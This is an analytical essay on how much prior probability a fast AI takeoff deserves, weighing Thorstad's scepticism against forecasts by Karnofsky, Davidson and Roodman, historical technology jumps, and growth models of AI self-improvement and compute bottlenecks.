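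The physicist Ernst Chladni argued in 1794 that meteorites came from space, and in 1802 the chemist Edward Howard found that stones from widely separated falls had a similar and unusual composition. The next year, thousands of stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy. The French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who collected matching accounts from people of different occupations and mapped the stones across an oval area several miles long. Rumour could explain a story about a falling stone, but not thousands of actual stones. Biot's report convinced most scientists.

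The scholars had mistaken their ignorance of a cause for proof that there was none. People who reject a fast takeoff only because nothing like it has happened may be making the same mistake.

The claim of cold fusion, by contrast, did not hold up. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing electricity through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Their main evidence was unexplained heat. But ordinary fusion of this kind should release about a trillion neutrons per second for every watt of heat, enough to endanger anyone in the room, and nobody detected anything close to that. Several leading laboratories also failed to reproduce the heat. By the end of the year, a panel for the US Department of Energy had found the evidence unpersuasive.

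Physicists were suspicious from the start, but they did not reject the claim just because it was unprecedented. They worked out what else should be true if the claim were correct, and checked whether it was. A claimed takeoff could be tested the same way. If a company announced that its AI had made ten years of progress in one, outsiders should be able to find many large improvements besides the one in the announcement.

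In September 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, which are very light particles, had travelled the 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector in Italy and arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The physicists had measured thousands of neutrinos, so chance was an extremely unlikely explanation, but they still asked others to look for a mistake. Neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 were already strong evidence against the result. They had reached Earth only hours before the star's light, and at the speed OPERA reported they would have arrived about four years before it.

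The error came mainly from a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Another detector in the same laboratory found no sign of faster-than-light travel, and in 2012 the OPERA team withdrew its result. Measuring more neutrinos would not have removed the error, because the faulty connection affected every measurement.

Measurements of AI progress can have the same weakness. If a model has seen a test's questions during training, repeating the test will not reveal the problem, but a new test written by people who had no part in the first one might.

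## How low should the prior probability of a fast takeoff be?

Thorstad thinks the prior should be low enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts explosive growth. He writes that defenders of the singularity hypothesis "owe us many excellent reasons" to find it credible. In his view, a few suggestive considerations or a demonstration that such growth is physically possible would not be enough, and we should give the hypothesis little credence until its defenders give those reasons.

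Thorstad doesn't say how low the prior should be. One chance in ten and one in 100,000 are both low, but evidence that makes the claim likely given the first prior could leave it very unlikely given the second. Other writers' estimates differ by a factor of thousands, partly because they are estimating the probability of different things. Thorstad's hypothesis also differs somewhat from the fast takeoff claim, since it sets no one-year limit but requires growth to continue until humans lose control of their fate.

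### The year of infinite population

Thorstad warns that fast growth often slows down. His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past population. Extended into the future, the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. On a curve like this, population doubles whenever the time left before the final date halves. As Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. According to the curve, it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

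The exact date was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), points out that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so its predicted range extends to 2032. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) adds that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would keep population in check.

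Shendruk found that the formula nevertheless stayed close to the real population until the 1990s. But population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, so the curve kept fitting for more than twenty years after the acceleration had stopped. The growth rate is therefore a better sign that an acceleration has ended than the total, which can stay close to the curve for a long time afterwards.

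The example is a good warning against trusting a curve just because it fits the past. It is weaker evidence that accelerating growth is rare, since population growth had been accelerating for most of two thousand years. More people had meant more inventions and more food, which supported still more people, until richer families began having fewer children. AI systems that do research don't depend on birth rates, though they may depend on something else that runs short, such as computing power. Whether their growth will slow in the same way depends on what could interrupt it, which we can't learn from the population curve.

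### One century among many

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the burden of proof in 2021. In his essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, he estimated the chance that AI able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology would arrive at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Karnofsky admits that such forecasts first struck him as too wild. He thinks this reaction usually reflects some simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very improbable. For example, when a startup's founder says it will be the next Google, we remember how many startups there are.

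On one such simple view, Karnofsky's claim about AI implies that we live in an exceptional century. He gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on how one defines a human. If our future is as long as our past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total. Only one can be the most important, which gives a prior of between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior drops below one in ten million.

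Karnofsky answers that this is plainly not an average century. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it cannot keep growing at the current rate for more than about another 80 centuries. If the crucial event is the founding of a stable galaxy-wide civilisation, and it will happen at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, then each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which it happens. Assuming instead a 10% chance that it happens within the next 100 centuries gives the same figure for each century.

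He concedes that one in 1,000 is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate. By Bayes' rule, he would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430 to get from one in 1,000 to 15–30%. That is strong evidence, but much weaker than the original calculation suggested he would need.

The prior for a fast takeoff should depend on how often a takeoff follows once AI can do research. The number of past centuries without one is a poor guide, because a takeoff was impossible before computers. Similarly, a woman who lives for 80 years and has one child gives birth in one week out of about 4,000, but that figure would badly underestimate her chance of giving birth this week if she were nine months pregnant. The comparison is too favorable to a fast takeoff in one respect, since pregnancies normally end in birth and nobody knows whether automated research normally ends in a takeoff.

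Karnofsky also distrusts any rule that would reliably lead people in the most important century to conclude that they live in an ordinary one. This objection is fair against people who refuse to consider evidence, but less persuasive against a low prior. People who start at one in 1,000 can still change their minds, and their initial belief that their century is ordinary would be correct in the other 999.

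### Sixty-four years of failure

Another approach is to ask how long people have been trying. Laplace imagined somebody who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the last *N* days. His rule of succession gives a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. This is the fraction of sunrises in the record after adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure. After three real sunrises, the rule gives 80% instead of certainty.

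Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers had been trying to build it since a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2020 they had failed for 64 years. The rule gives a probability of 65/66 that they would fail again in 2021, 66/67 for 2022, and so on. Multiplying the 16 fractions up to 2036 gives 65/81, or about an 80% chance of failing every year, which leaves roughly a one in five chance of AGI by 2036.

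Davidson rejects this result because the rule's initial probabilities are far too high. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), it would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a first-year chance that he estimates from other ambitious technologies that scientists have seriously tried to build, and from inventions that transformed work and society. He settles on one in 300, with a plausible range from one in 1,000 to one in 100. In his version, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + *n*) after *n* years of failure, or one in 364 after 64 years. The chances of failure in each of the next 16 years multiply to 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

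The long record of failure makes little difference in this calculation. Sixty-four years without success reduced the annual chance only from one in 300 to one in 364. A much lower estimate requires assuming, before anyone had tried, that AGI would take many centuries.

Counting years also treats 1960 and 2020 as equal attempts, although far more people were working on AI in 2020. When Davidson counted attempts by growth in research effort instead, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose to 8%, and when he used growth in computing power, it rose to 15%. He gave the three versions equal weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimates were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with ranges of 1–18% and 5–35%. He set the weights by intuition and calls many of the inputs highly subjective.

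Davidson argues that his method doesn't give a respectable probability to the arrival of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone, because people have sought such things for far longer than AGI, no serious scientific field expects to find them, and they may well be impossible. AGI also differs from them because the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. A fast takeoff has no such precedent in nature. Brains took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and no known animal has redesigned its own brain and then used the improved one to do it again. Anyone who adapts Davidson's method to fast takeoffs should therefore reserve more than 10% for the possibility that they can't happen.

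A takeoff also requires that AI can do the research, that the returns to research stay high, and that no bottleneck intervenes. Davidson shows that adding requirements quickly lowers a near-term probability. Under Laplace's original rule, one unmet requirement has a 20% chance of being met by 2036, two independent ones have a 4% chance of both being met, and three have a 0.8% chance. But he considers the assumption of independence aggressive, and for a takeoff it probably is, since a discovery that makes AI much better at research might also help it get around a bottleneck.

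### Ten thousand years of growth

Over a long enough period, explosive growth looks more like a continuation of past growth than a departure from it, which is how both of these methods treat it. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to estimates of total world output since 10,000 BCE. In his preferred version, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy raised to the power 0.55, so an economy ten times larger grows about three and a half times as fast. When the model is extended forward, output becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median year and only a one in 10^69 chance that this never happens.

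Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally, since it would break the laws of physics. He reads it as a sign that output may still grow enormously, most likely because of AI, or that the economy may collapse because growth destroys something it depends on. The 10^-69 probability also assumes that the model is right. If there is even a 1% chance that the pattern has ended, as it did for population, that chance is so much larger that the 10^-69 no longer matters.

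There is good reason to suspect that growth has stopped accelerating. Output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and world population growth is slowing. Roodman replies that economists have no simple theory of why growth should be steady. In standard models, growth stays constant only if the economist assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate. If technology, labour and capital all grow out of previous output, growth normally speeds up or dies away. Growth can speed up even if each new idea is harder to find than the last, because a larger economy can pay for much more research.

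A reader of *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, used Roodman's result to challenge the burden of proof. The reader considers accelerating growth one of the more robust patterns in world history and doesn't find it extraordinary to suggest that it will roughly continue. The argument has some force, because acceleration can look normal or abnormal depending on whether we consider 150 years or 10,000. But for most of those 10,000 years output grew mainly because population did, so Roodman's curve and von Foerster's largely describe the same acceleration. Von Foerster's curve has already failed to predict population, which makes Roodman's output curve harder to trust.

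The number of past accelerations is also uncertain. Karnofsky mentions a debate about whether growth has sped up continuously or in a few separate steps, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The economist Robin Hanson took the second view and, as Roodman reports, suggested that the economy would double within days in the next era. That is one of the few growth forecasts that would count as a fast takeoff, but Hanson extrapolated from only a handful of transitions.

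Most economic forecasts concern something much slower than a fast takeoff. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible this century. At 30% a year, an economy doubles every two years and eight months and takes 26 years to grow a thousandfold. A prior for explosive growth is only loosely connected to a prior for a fast takeoff, because explosive growth could come from AI that improved steadily for decades, and a sudden leap in AI capability could take years to affect total output.

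### Earlier predictions about AI

Karnofsky cites a review of past forecasts which found that failed predictions of human-level AI have been less constant over the decades than sceptics sometimes claim. Excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and after that few experts expected it soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Karnofsky concludes that expectations were probably too high in the early period, but that this does not justify a massive burden of proof today.

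He seems right about the size of the penalty, but where to apply it is a separate question. Failed predictions show that people predict great advances in AI whether or not the advances are coming. This makes a new prediction weaker evidence, just as frequent false reports of miracles weaken the next report. It makes the advance itself less likely only to the extent that each failure shows the problem is hard, which Davidson's method already takes into account. The old predictions were also mostly about when AI would reach the human level, so they provide almost no record of how well people forecast the speed of progress after that.

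### Sudden jumps in technology

The prior most relevant to speed is how often other technologies have jumped suddenly. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts and updated until 2020, examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. If a record normally rises by two units a year and then rises by 200 in five years, a century of progress has arrived 95 years early.

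The researchers found ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace. One of the largest was the invention of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Such jumps occurred at least once in 32% of the trends, at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. Because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, they treat these figures as a loose upper bound.

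*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a less biased sample of 50 technologies from a list on Wikipedia. It classes 12 of them, or 24%, as having had a big jump. The post guesses that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives about 10% of technologies and, again, about 0.1% a year. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that broad categories such as robotics contain many technologies, so the rate for any single one should be lower. For AI, the post raises its estimate to 30%, with perhaps a 2% chance each year if such a jump happens at all, but acknowledges that this adjustment isn't principled.

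The AI Impacts study included two trends in AI, image recognition and chess, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at its previous rate. This is only slight evidence against sudden jumps in AI, because there are just two trends and humans did the research behind both.

How extraordinary a jump looks can also depend on the trend it is compared with. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it. The ship was around 400 years early compared with steady exponential growth in the size of warships. But warships had been growing hyperbolically, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The ship lost money, and it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger one, so the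 trend that made it look almost normal failed soon afterward.

The century-long threshold doesn't suit AI, because AI has been improving so quickly. If efficiency doubles every nine months, as Cunningham and colleagues say it has since 2019, ten years of progress multiplies it about ten-thousandfold. A gain that large in one year would already count as a fast takeoff, but a century of progress would be a gain of about 10^40-fold. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly pointed out that a sudden ten-thousandfold increase in the cost of the largest AI project in 2020 would have put it less than four years ahead of the trend. The rate of 0.1% a year is therefore for jumps that would be implausibly large in AI, though they are ordinary in size for slow technologies.

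A takeoff is more like a lasting change in the rate of progress than a single jump. Grace counted at least one sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick count, but it suggests that abrupt accelerations are fairly common in the history of technology. An acceleration of several hundredfold, or one that continued through many rounds of improvement, would be much rarer.

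A similar point clears up a dispute in the comments on the *Summary* post, where a reader asked why an intelligence explosion must be "sustained" if a few days would be enough. Thorstad replied that brief acceleration would resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. He added that people could instead predict one or a few giant leaps, but then they could no longer appeal to repeated self-improvement. Both are right if "sustained" refers to the number of doublings. A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, whether they happen over a week or a century, and diminishing returns could stop the process at any of them.

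### How much evidence each prior requires

The table lists the main estimates, what each one concerns, and the Bayes factor that would raise it to 50%.

| Basis for the prior | What it concerns | Prior | Factor needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One century in 100,000 | This is the most important century | 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 |
| One century in 1,000, and Karnofsky's revision | This is the most important century | 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
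| AI Impacts | A jump of over a century in one trend, in a given year | about 1 in 1,000 | about 999 |
| Davidson | AGI by 2036 | 8% | 11.5 |
| Davidson | AGI by 2100 | 20% | 4 |

None of these is a prior for a fast takeoff. To get one from Davidson's figures, we have to multiply them by the chance that AGI would lead to a takeoff. If we borrow the rough figure of 10% for large jumps in technology, the prior is 0.8% by 2036 and 2% by 2100, and the evidence needs factors of 124 and 49 to reach even odds. If we use 50% instead, the priors are 4% and 10%, and the factors fall to 24 and 9. These are loose estimates, partly because AI might automate AI research before it can do every other kind of work. But they show that a sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence with a factor of about 100, and that asking for 100,000 requires special justification.

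Doubt about which method is right makes the lowest priors especially hard to defend. Suppose someone is 90% confident that one in 100,000 is the right prior for a fast takeoff and gives a 10% chance to reasoning that leads to 8%. Their overall prior is the weighted average, just over 0.8%, and the Bayes factor they need to reach even odds drops from 99,999 to 124. To stay near one in 100,000, they would have to be almost certain that every method with a higher answer is worthless. This argument works only for methods that deserve a real share of our confidence, as Davidson's seems to, because anybody can invent a method that gives a high prior to anything.

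### What has changed since 2021

Davidson wanted a starting estimate for someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI, so he left out evidence of what AI systems could do. In 2021, he thought that evidence should lower the estimate for the next few years, because AI was nowhere near matching people at tasks such as running a company, writing a novel or "conducting scientific research".

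That reason for lowering it is much weaker now that AI does, by Anthropic's estimate, about a quarter of the company's research and development. Davidson's method cannot account for this change. If 2026 ends without AGI, the version that counts calendar years will lower the annual chance of AGI from one in 364 to one in 370, even though AI has begun to do research. With only ten years left until 2036, the chance of AGI by then will also fall from 4% to 2.6%.

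The 2021 figures can still serve as priors, since a prior is meant to exclude later evidence. But 8% is out of date as an estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036.

### Does "extraordinary" count twice?

Thorstad lists five reasons for doubt. The first is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The others are that ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks slow growth, that physical limits stop it, and that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing resources behind it. By his own definition, calling the claim extraordinary means that it has a low prior, so the first reason itself needs support, and the other four are the obvious support for it. If the prior is low because of them, the first is not an additional reason for doubt.

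Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, before considering obstacles such as diminishing returns and bottlenecks. They then decide that what we know about these obstacles is four times as probable if no fast takeoff is coming. The odds fall to 1 to 36, a probability of 2.7%. If they divide by four again because the claim is extraordinary, the odds fall to 1 to 144, or 0.7%. Believers would then need evidence four times as strong to reach the same conclusion, although nobody has learned anything new.

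Thorstad could reply that he had a separate reason in mind, that very few things of any kind have grown so fast for so long. His population example suggests this reason, and it would be a legitimate starting point. It would reduce the overlap but not eliminate it. Growth usually stops because ideas run out, some input becomes scarce or a physical limit intervenes. Sustained growth is rare largely because of these obstacles, so a prior based on that rarity already reflects them. He could count them again only to the extent that they are worse for AI than they were for everything else.

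Believers can make the same mistake in the other direction. Karnofsky thinks this century is special partly because computers so quickly came to compete with people at recognising speech and images. If that progress raises the prior, it can't also count as new evidence for a takeoff. The same goes for AI's growing share of research. Someone who starts from Davidson's estimate can count everything AI has done since 2020 as evidence, but someone whose prior already reflects what AI can do today can count only later developments.

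## Can a model of self-improvement count as strong evidence?

In October 2013, two mathematicians argued in public about whether theories of an intelligence explosion deserve any weight. One of them, the applied mathematician David Sumpter, wrote in *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (2013) that models can't answer questions about the distant future without data, though he did not rule out an intelligence explosion. He imagined someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees a wheeled chariot for the first time and predicts horseless chariots, tracks that cover the planet, and flying machines whose bombs destroy cities. All of these predictions come true, but Sumpter thinks the person's neighbours are still right to call them nonsense, because a passing chariot is hardly any evidence for flying bombers. It is much better evidence that someone could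 build a four-wheeled wagon to bring in the harvest.

Olle Häggström (2013) replied to Sumpter the next day in a blog post, *No nonsense*. He was agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion would happen, but he thought people could test a theory of one by testing its parts. He compared this to climate science, where scientists take forecasts of the distant future seriously, even though nobody can check them today, because they follow from things we can check, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. He also denied that a much harder achievement must be much less probable. He had finished the Gothenburg half marathon in all 16 of his attempts, so he gave himself a 99.5% chance of completing the first 500 metres of the next one and a 97% chance of finishing it.

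Sumpter answered that the running forecast works because there is plenty of data on Häggström's running. He said a model of an intelligence explosion would have many parameters that nobody could estimate. He could build plausible models that predicted an explosion and equally plausible ones that did not.

That was a fair objection in 2013, but it does not apply to every model of something unprecedented. Nobody had produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction before Enrico Fermi built the Chicago reactor. As Yudkowsky recounts, Fermi calculated in advance that the reactor would become able to sustain one between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. With the 57th layer in place and cadmium rods holding the reaction back, he ordered one rod pulled out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the neutron count would climb without levelling off. His model was strong evidence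 for an unprecedented event because he understood neutrons and uranium well enough to put numbers into it. Models of self-improvement have become much more specific since 2013, but their numbers are still not nearly as good as Fermi's.

### Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments

The best-known philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion contained hardly any numbers. Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that greater intelligence always brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. To support it, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

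Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It can't show that the thesis will keep holding through many rounds of improvement. He also points out that Chalmers moves from a claim about intelligence to one about design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing computers.

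Both objections seem right, and the thesis also leaves out how long each generation lasts. If each system is 10% more capable than the one that built it, a thousandfold gain takes about 72 generations. That is a fast takeoff if each generation lasts five days, but a slow one if each lasts a year.

Bostrom's argument does include time, because his equation gives a rate of improvement: design effort ("optimisation power") divided by difficulty ("recalcitrance"). He supposes that AI capability doubles every 18 months while people apply a constant effort. Each doubling then adds twice as much capability as the one before for the same effort, so the difficulty must halve each time. He then supposes that the AI supplies effort in proportion to its capability. Whenever capability doubles, the effort doubles and the difficulty halves, so capability rises four times as fast. If the AI starts out contributing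 as much as the people, who carry on as before, his curve reaches infinity at month 18.

Thorstad answers that Bostrom has misread the history of computing. The 18-month doubling roughly matches Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the effort behind Moore's law rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 rather than staying constant. Thorstad also argues that the number of transistors doesn't measure intelligence. If it did, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

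Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as that programmers could quickly tidy up the first computer emulation of a brain, or that an AI could read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think that together they would produce an explosion. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, but Thorstad thinks this restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

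Thorstad is right that Bostrom should not have assumed constant effort. But correcting this assumption does not rule out an intelligence explosion. If AI supplies the effort, it matters whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty of making further improvements.

### The growth model now in use

Most recent work compares the two with a model adapted from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of economic growth. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given chip, and let *R* be the amount of research that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, the model is:

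growth rate of *S* = *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research helps. It is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the research doubles the growth rate. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same amount of research produces half the growth rate once software is four times as good.

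Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *S*. Replacing *R* with *S* gives:

growth rate of *S* = *S*^λ × *S*^(−β) = *S*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state the condition for speeding up as *r* > 1, where *r* is λ divided by β. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. (Ord uses *r* for 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 in the same cases.) Bostrom's assumptions amount to setting λ to 1 and β to zero, so ideas never get harder to find.

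If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, *r* is 1.25, and each time software doubles, its growth rate rises by about 7%. If the first doubling takes a month, the eleventh takes half a month, and software is a billion times better after 13 months. With β = 0.6 instead, *r* is 0.83 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%. The eleventh doubling then takes two months, and the billionfold gain takes eight years.

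Over a single year, however, the starting speed can matter more than *r*. For the two cases above, the table shows how many years of progress at today's pace would happen in the first year after full automation. It assumes that today's pace is one doubling every nine months.

| Time for the first doubling | Progress in the first year if *r* = 0.83 | Progress in the first year if *r* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
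| 9 months | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 months | 2.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 months | 3.9 years | 5.6 years |
| 1 month | 6.7 years | 17.6 years |

If automation makes the first doubling fast enough, almost seven years of progress can fit into one year even though growth is slowing. An *r* of 1.25 makes almost no difference in the first year if automation does not raise the initial speed.

This helps to explain why Forethought, using the same kind of model, puts the probability of more than three years of progress in one year at about 60%, but the probability of more than ten years at only about 20%. A high starting speed can be enough to produce three years of progress, but ten years requires growth to stay fast through about 13 doublings, which is difficult unless *r* stays above 1.

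### Where the obstacles enter the model

Thorstad's four specific reasons for doubt affect different parts of this model. The first is that good ideas become harder to find, which the model represents with β. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't make the remaining discoveries any easier. He adds that even a slight decline in productivity becomes very large after many rounds of self-improvement.

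That last step does not follow, because the number of AI researchers also multiplies with each round. Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples of declining productivity, shows why this matters. When growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of research effort. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That gives an *r* of about 5. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, yet by this measure the returns were far above the threshold. Chip progress still wasn't explosive, because chips weren't doing the research and each new generation needed expensive factories. So diminishing returns, though certain, prevent an explosion only if β is larger than λ.

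Physical limits put a ceiling on *S*, and the relevant limit here is how much more efficient software could become. Thorstad suspects that some algorithms are already close to the best possible. Thorstad also notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, but this model already holds hardware fixed. Ord adds other possible ceilings, such as the most that any neural network could do with a given amount of computing power, or a lack of training data in some subjects. A ceiling determines how large an explosion could get. If software can double only five more times, even a very high *r* produces less than four years' worth of progress.

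Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and in predictions of the weather, protein structures and oil reserves. Yudkowsky describes an extreme version, in which improvement is the logarithm of the work invested. A million units of work would then produce six units of improvement, and reinvesting those six would raise the total to about 6.000003. Yudkowsky doubts that intelligence works this way, because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this comparison is oversimplified.

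Ord weakens the evidence from games by pointing out that the standard chess rating is logarithmic. If we instead measure a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent, a steady rise in its rating becomes exponential growth. This reply does not address the evidence from the weather or oil reserves, and it also means that believers can't prove much by choosing a scale on which progress looks exponential.

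The model mostly avoids the problem by counting AI researchers instead of measuring their intelligence. But more researchers may not substitute for better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and reasonably finds this implausible.

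Its own model therefore requires that AI become efficient enough and that the share of research tasks it can do at all grow fast enough. The second condition addresses one of Thorstad's bottlenecks. If AI makes nine tenths of a process instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. An explosion can continue only if AI keeps taking over parts of what remains. The paper estimates the returns for this condition from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. The estimate is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so even this condition might fail.

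### How large is *r*?

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Whitfill for Epoch AI, estimates *r* in two ways. The first uses the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for the three fields. The uncertainty is large, partly because ideas spread between fields. Language models rely on residual connections, for instance, which owe much to work on computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the researchers who developed them there.

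For the other estimate, Ho and Whitfill looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They estimate that its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, so combined inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew slightly more slowly, about threefold a year, so *r* is about 0.96. This may be too low, because OpenAI also benefited from academic research, where staff and computing power probably grew more slowly.

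*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the newest of these studies, estimates the efficiency returns, which correspond to *r*, at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations, but the model leaves out an important obstacle, the computing power needed for experiments and training.

### Can labour replace computing power?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. If computing power for experiments is scarce, a million extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* explains how economists would state this objection. In one version of their standard formula, with equal weight on computing power *K* and labour *L*, the pace of progress is:

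(½ *K*^(−0.2) + ½ *L*^(−0.2))^(−5)

Both quantities and the pace start at 1. If labour grows without limit, the second term approaches zero, and the pace can never exceed 2^5, or 32. Davidson puts the limit at about 30, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

A bottleneck that limits the pace of progress to 30 times today's rules out endless acceleration, and so an explosion in the mathematical sense, but it still allows a very rapid burst. If the pace jumped thirtyfold at once and ideas then became harder to find at either of the rates used in the table, the first year would still bring between five and seven years of progress at today's pace.

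How well labour can replace computing power is partly an empirical question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in that time. If firms respond by using far more of it per employee, that suggests the two can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when two inputs replace each other easily and below 1 when each is of limited use without the other.

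In their basic model, the elasticity is 2.58, so when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, firms use about 2.6% more computing power per employee. At that elasticity, an explosion depends on the usual condition that *r* is above 1.

Their other model counts experiments instead of computing power, on the assumption that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Training runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. In this model, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed number of human researchers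 could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions depending on what counts as an experiment, and the data are not enough to decide which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research computing to training computing only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was one to three, and they applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs in the second model. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

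The bottleneck would matter less if experiments could stay small. Better software would then let the same chips run more AI researchers and more experiments, so both inputs would grow together. Chan and colleagues say researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but such experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models.

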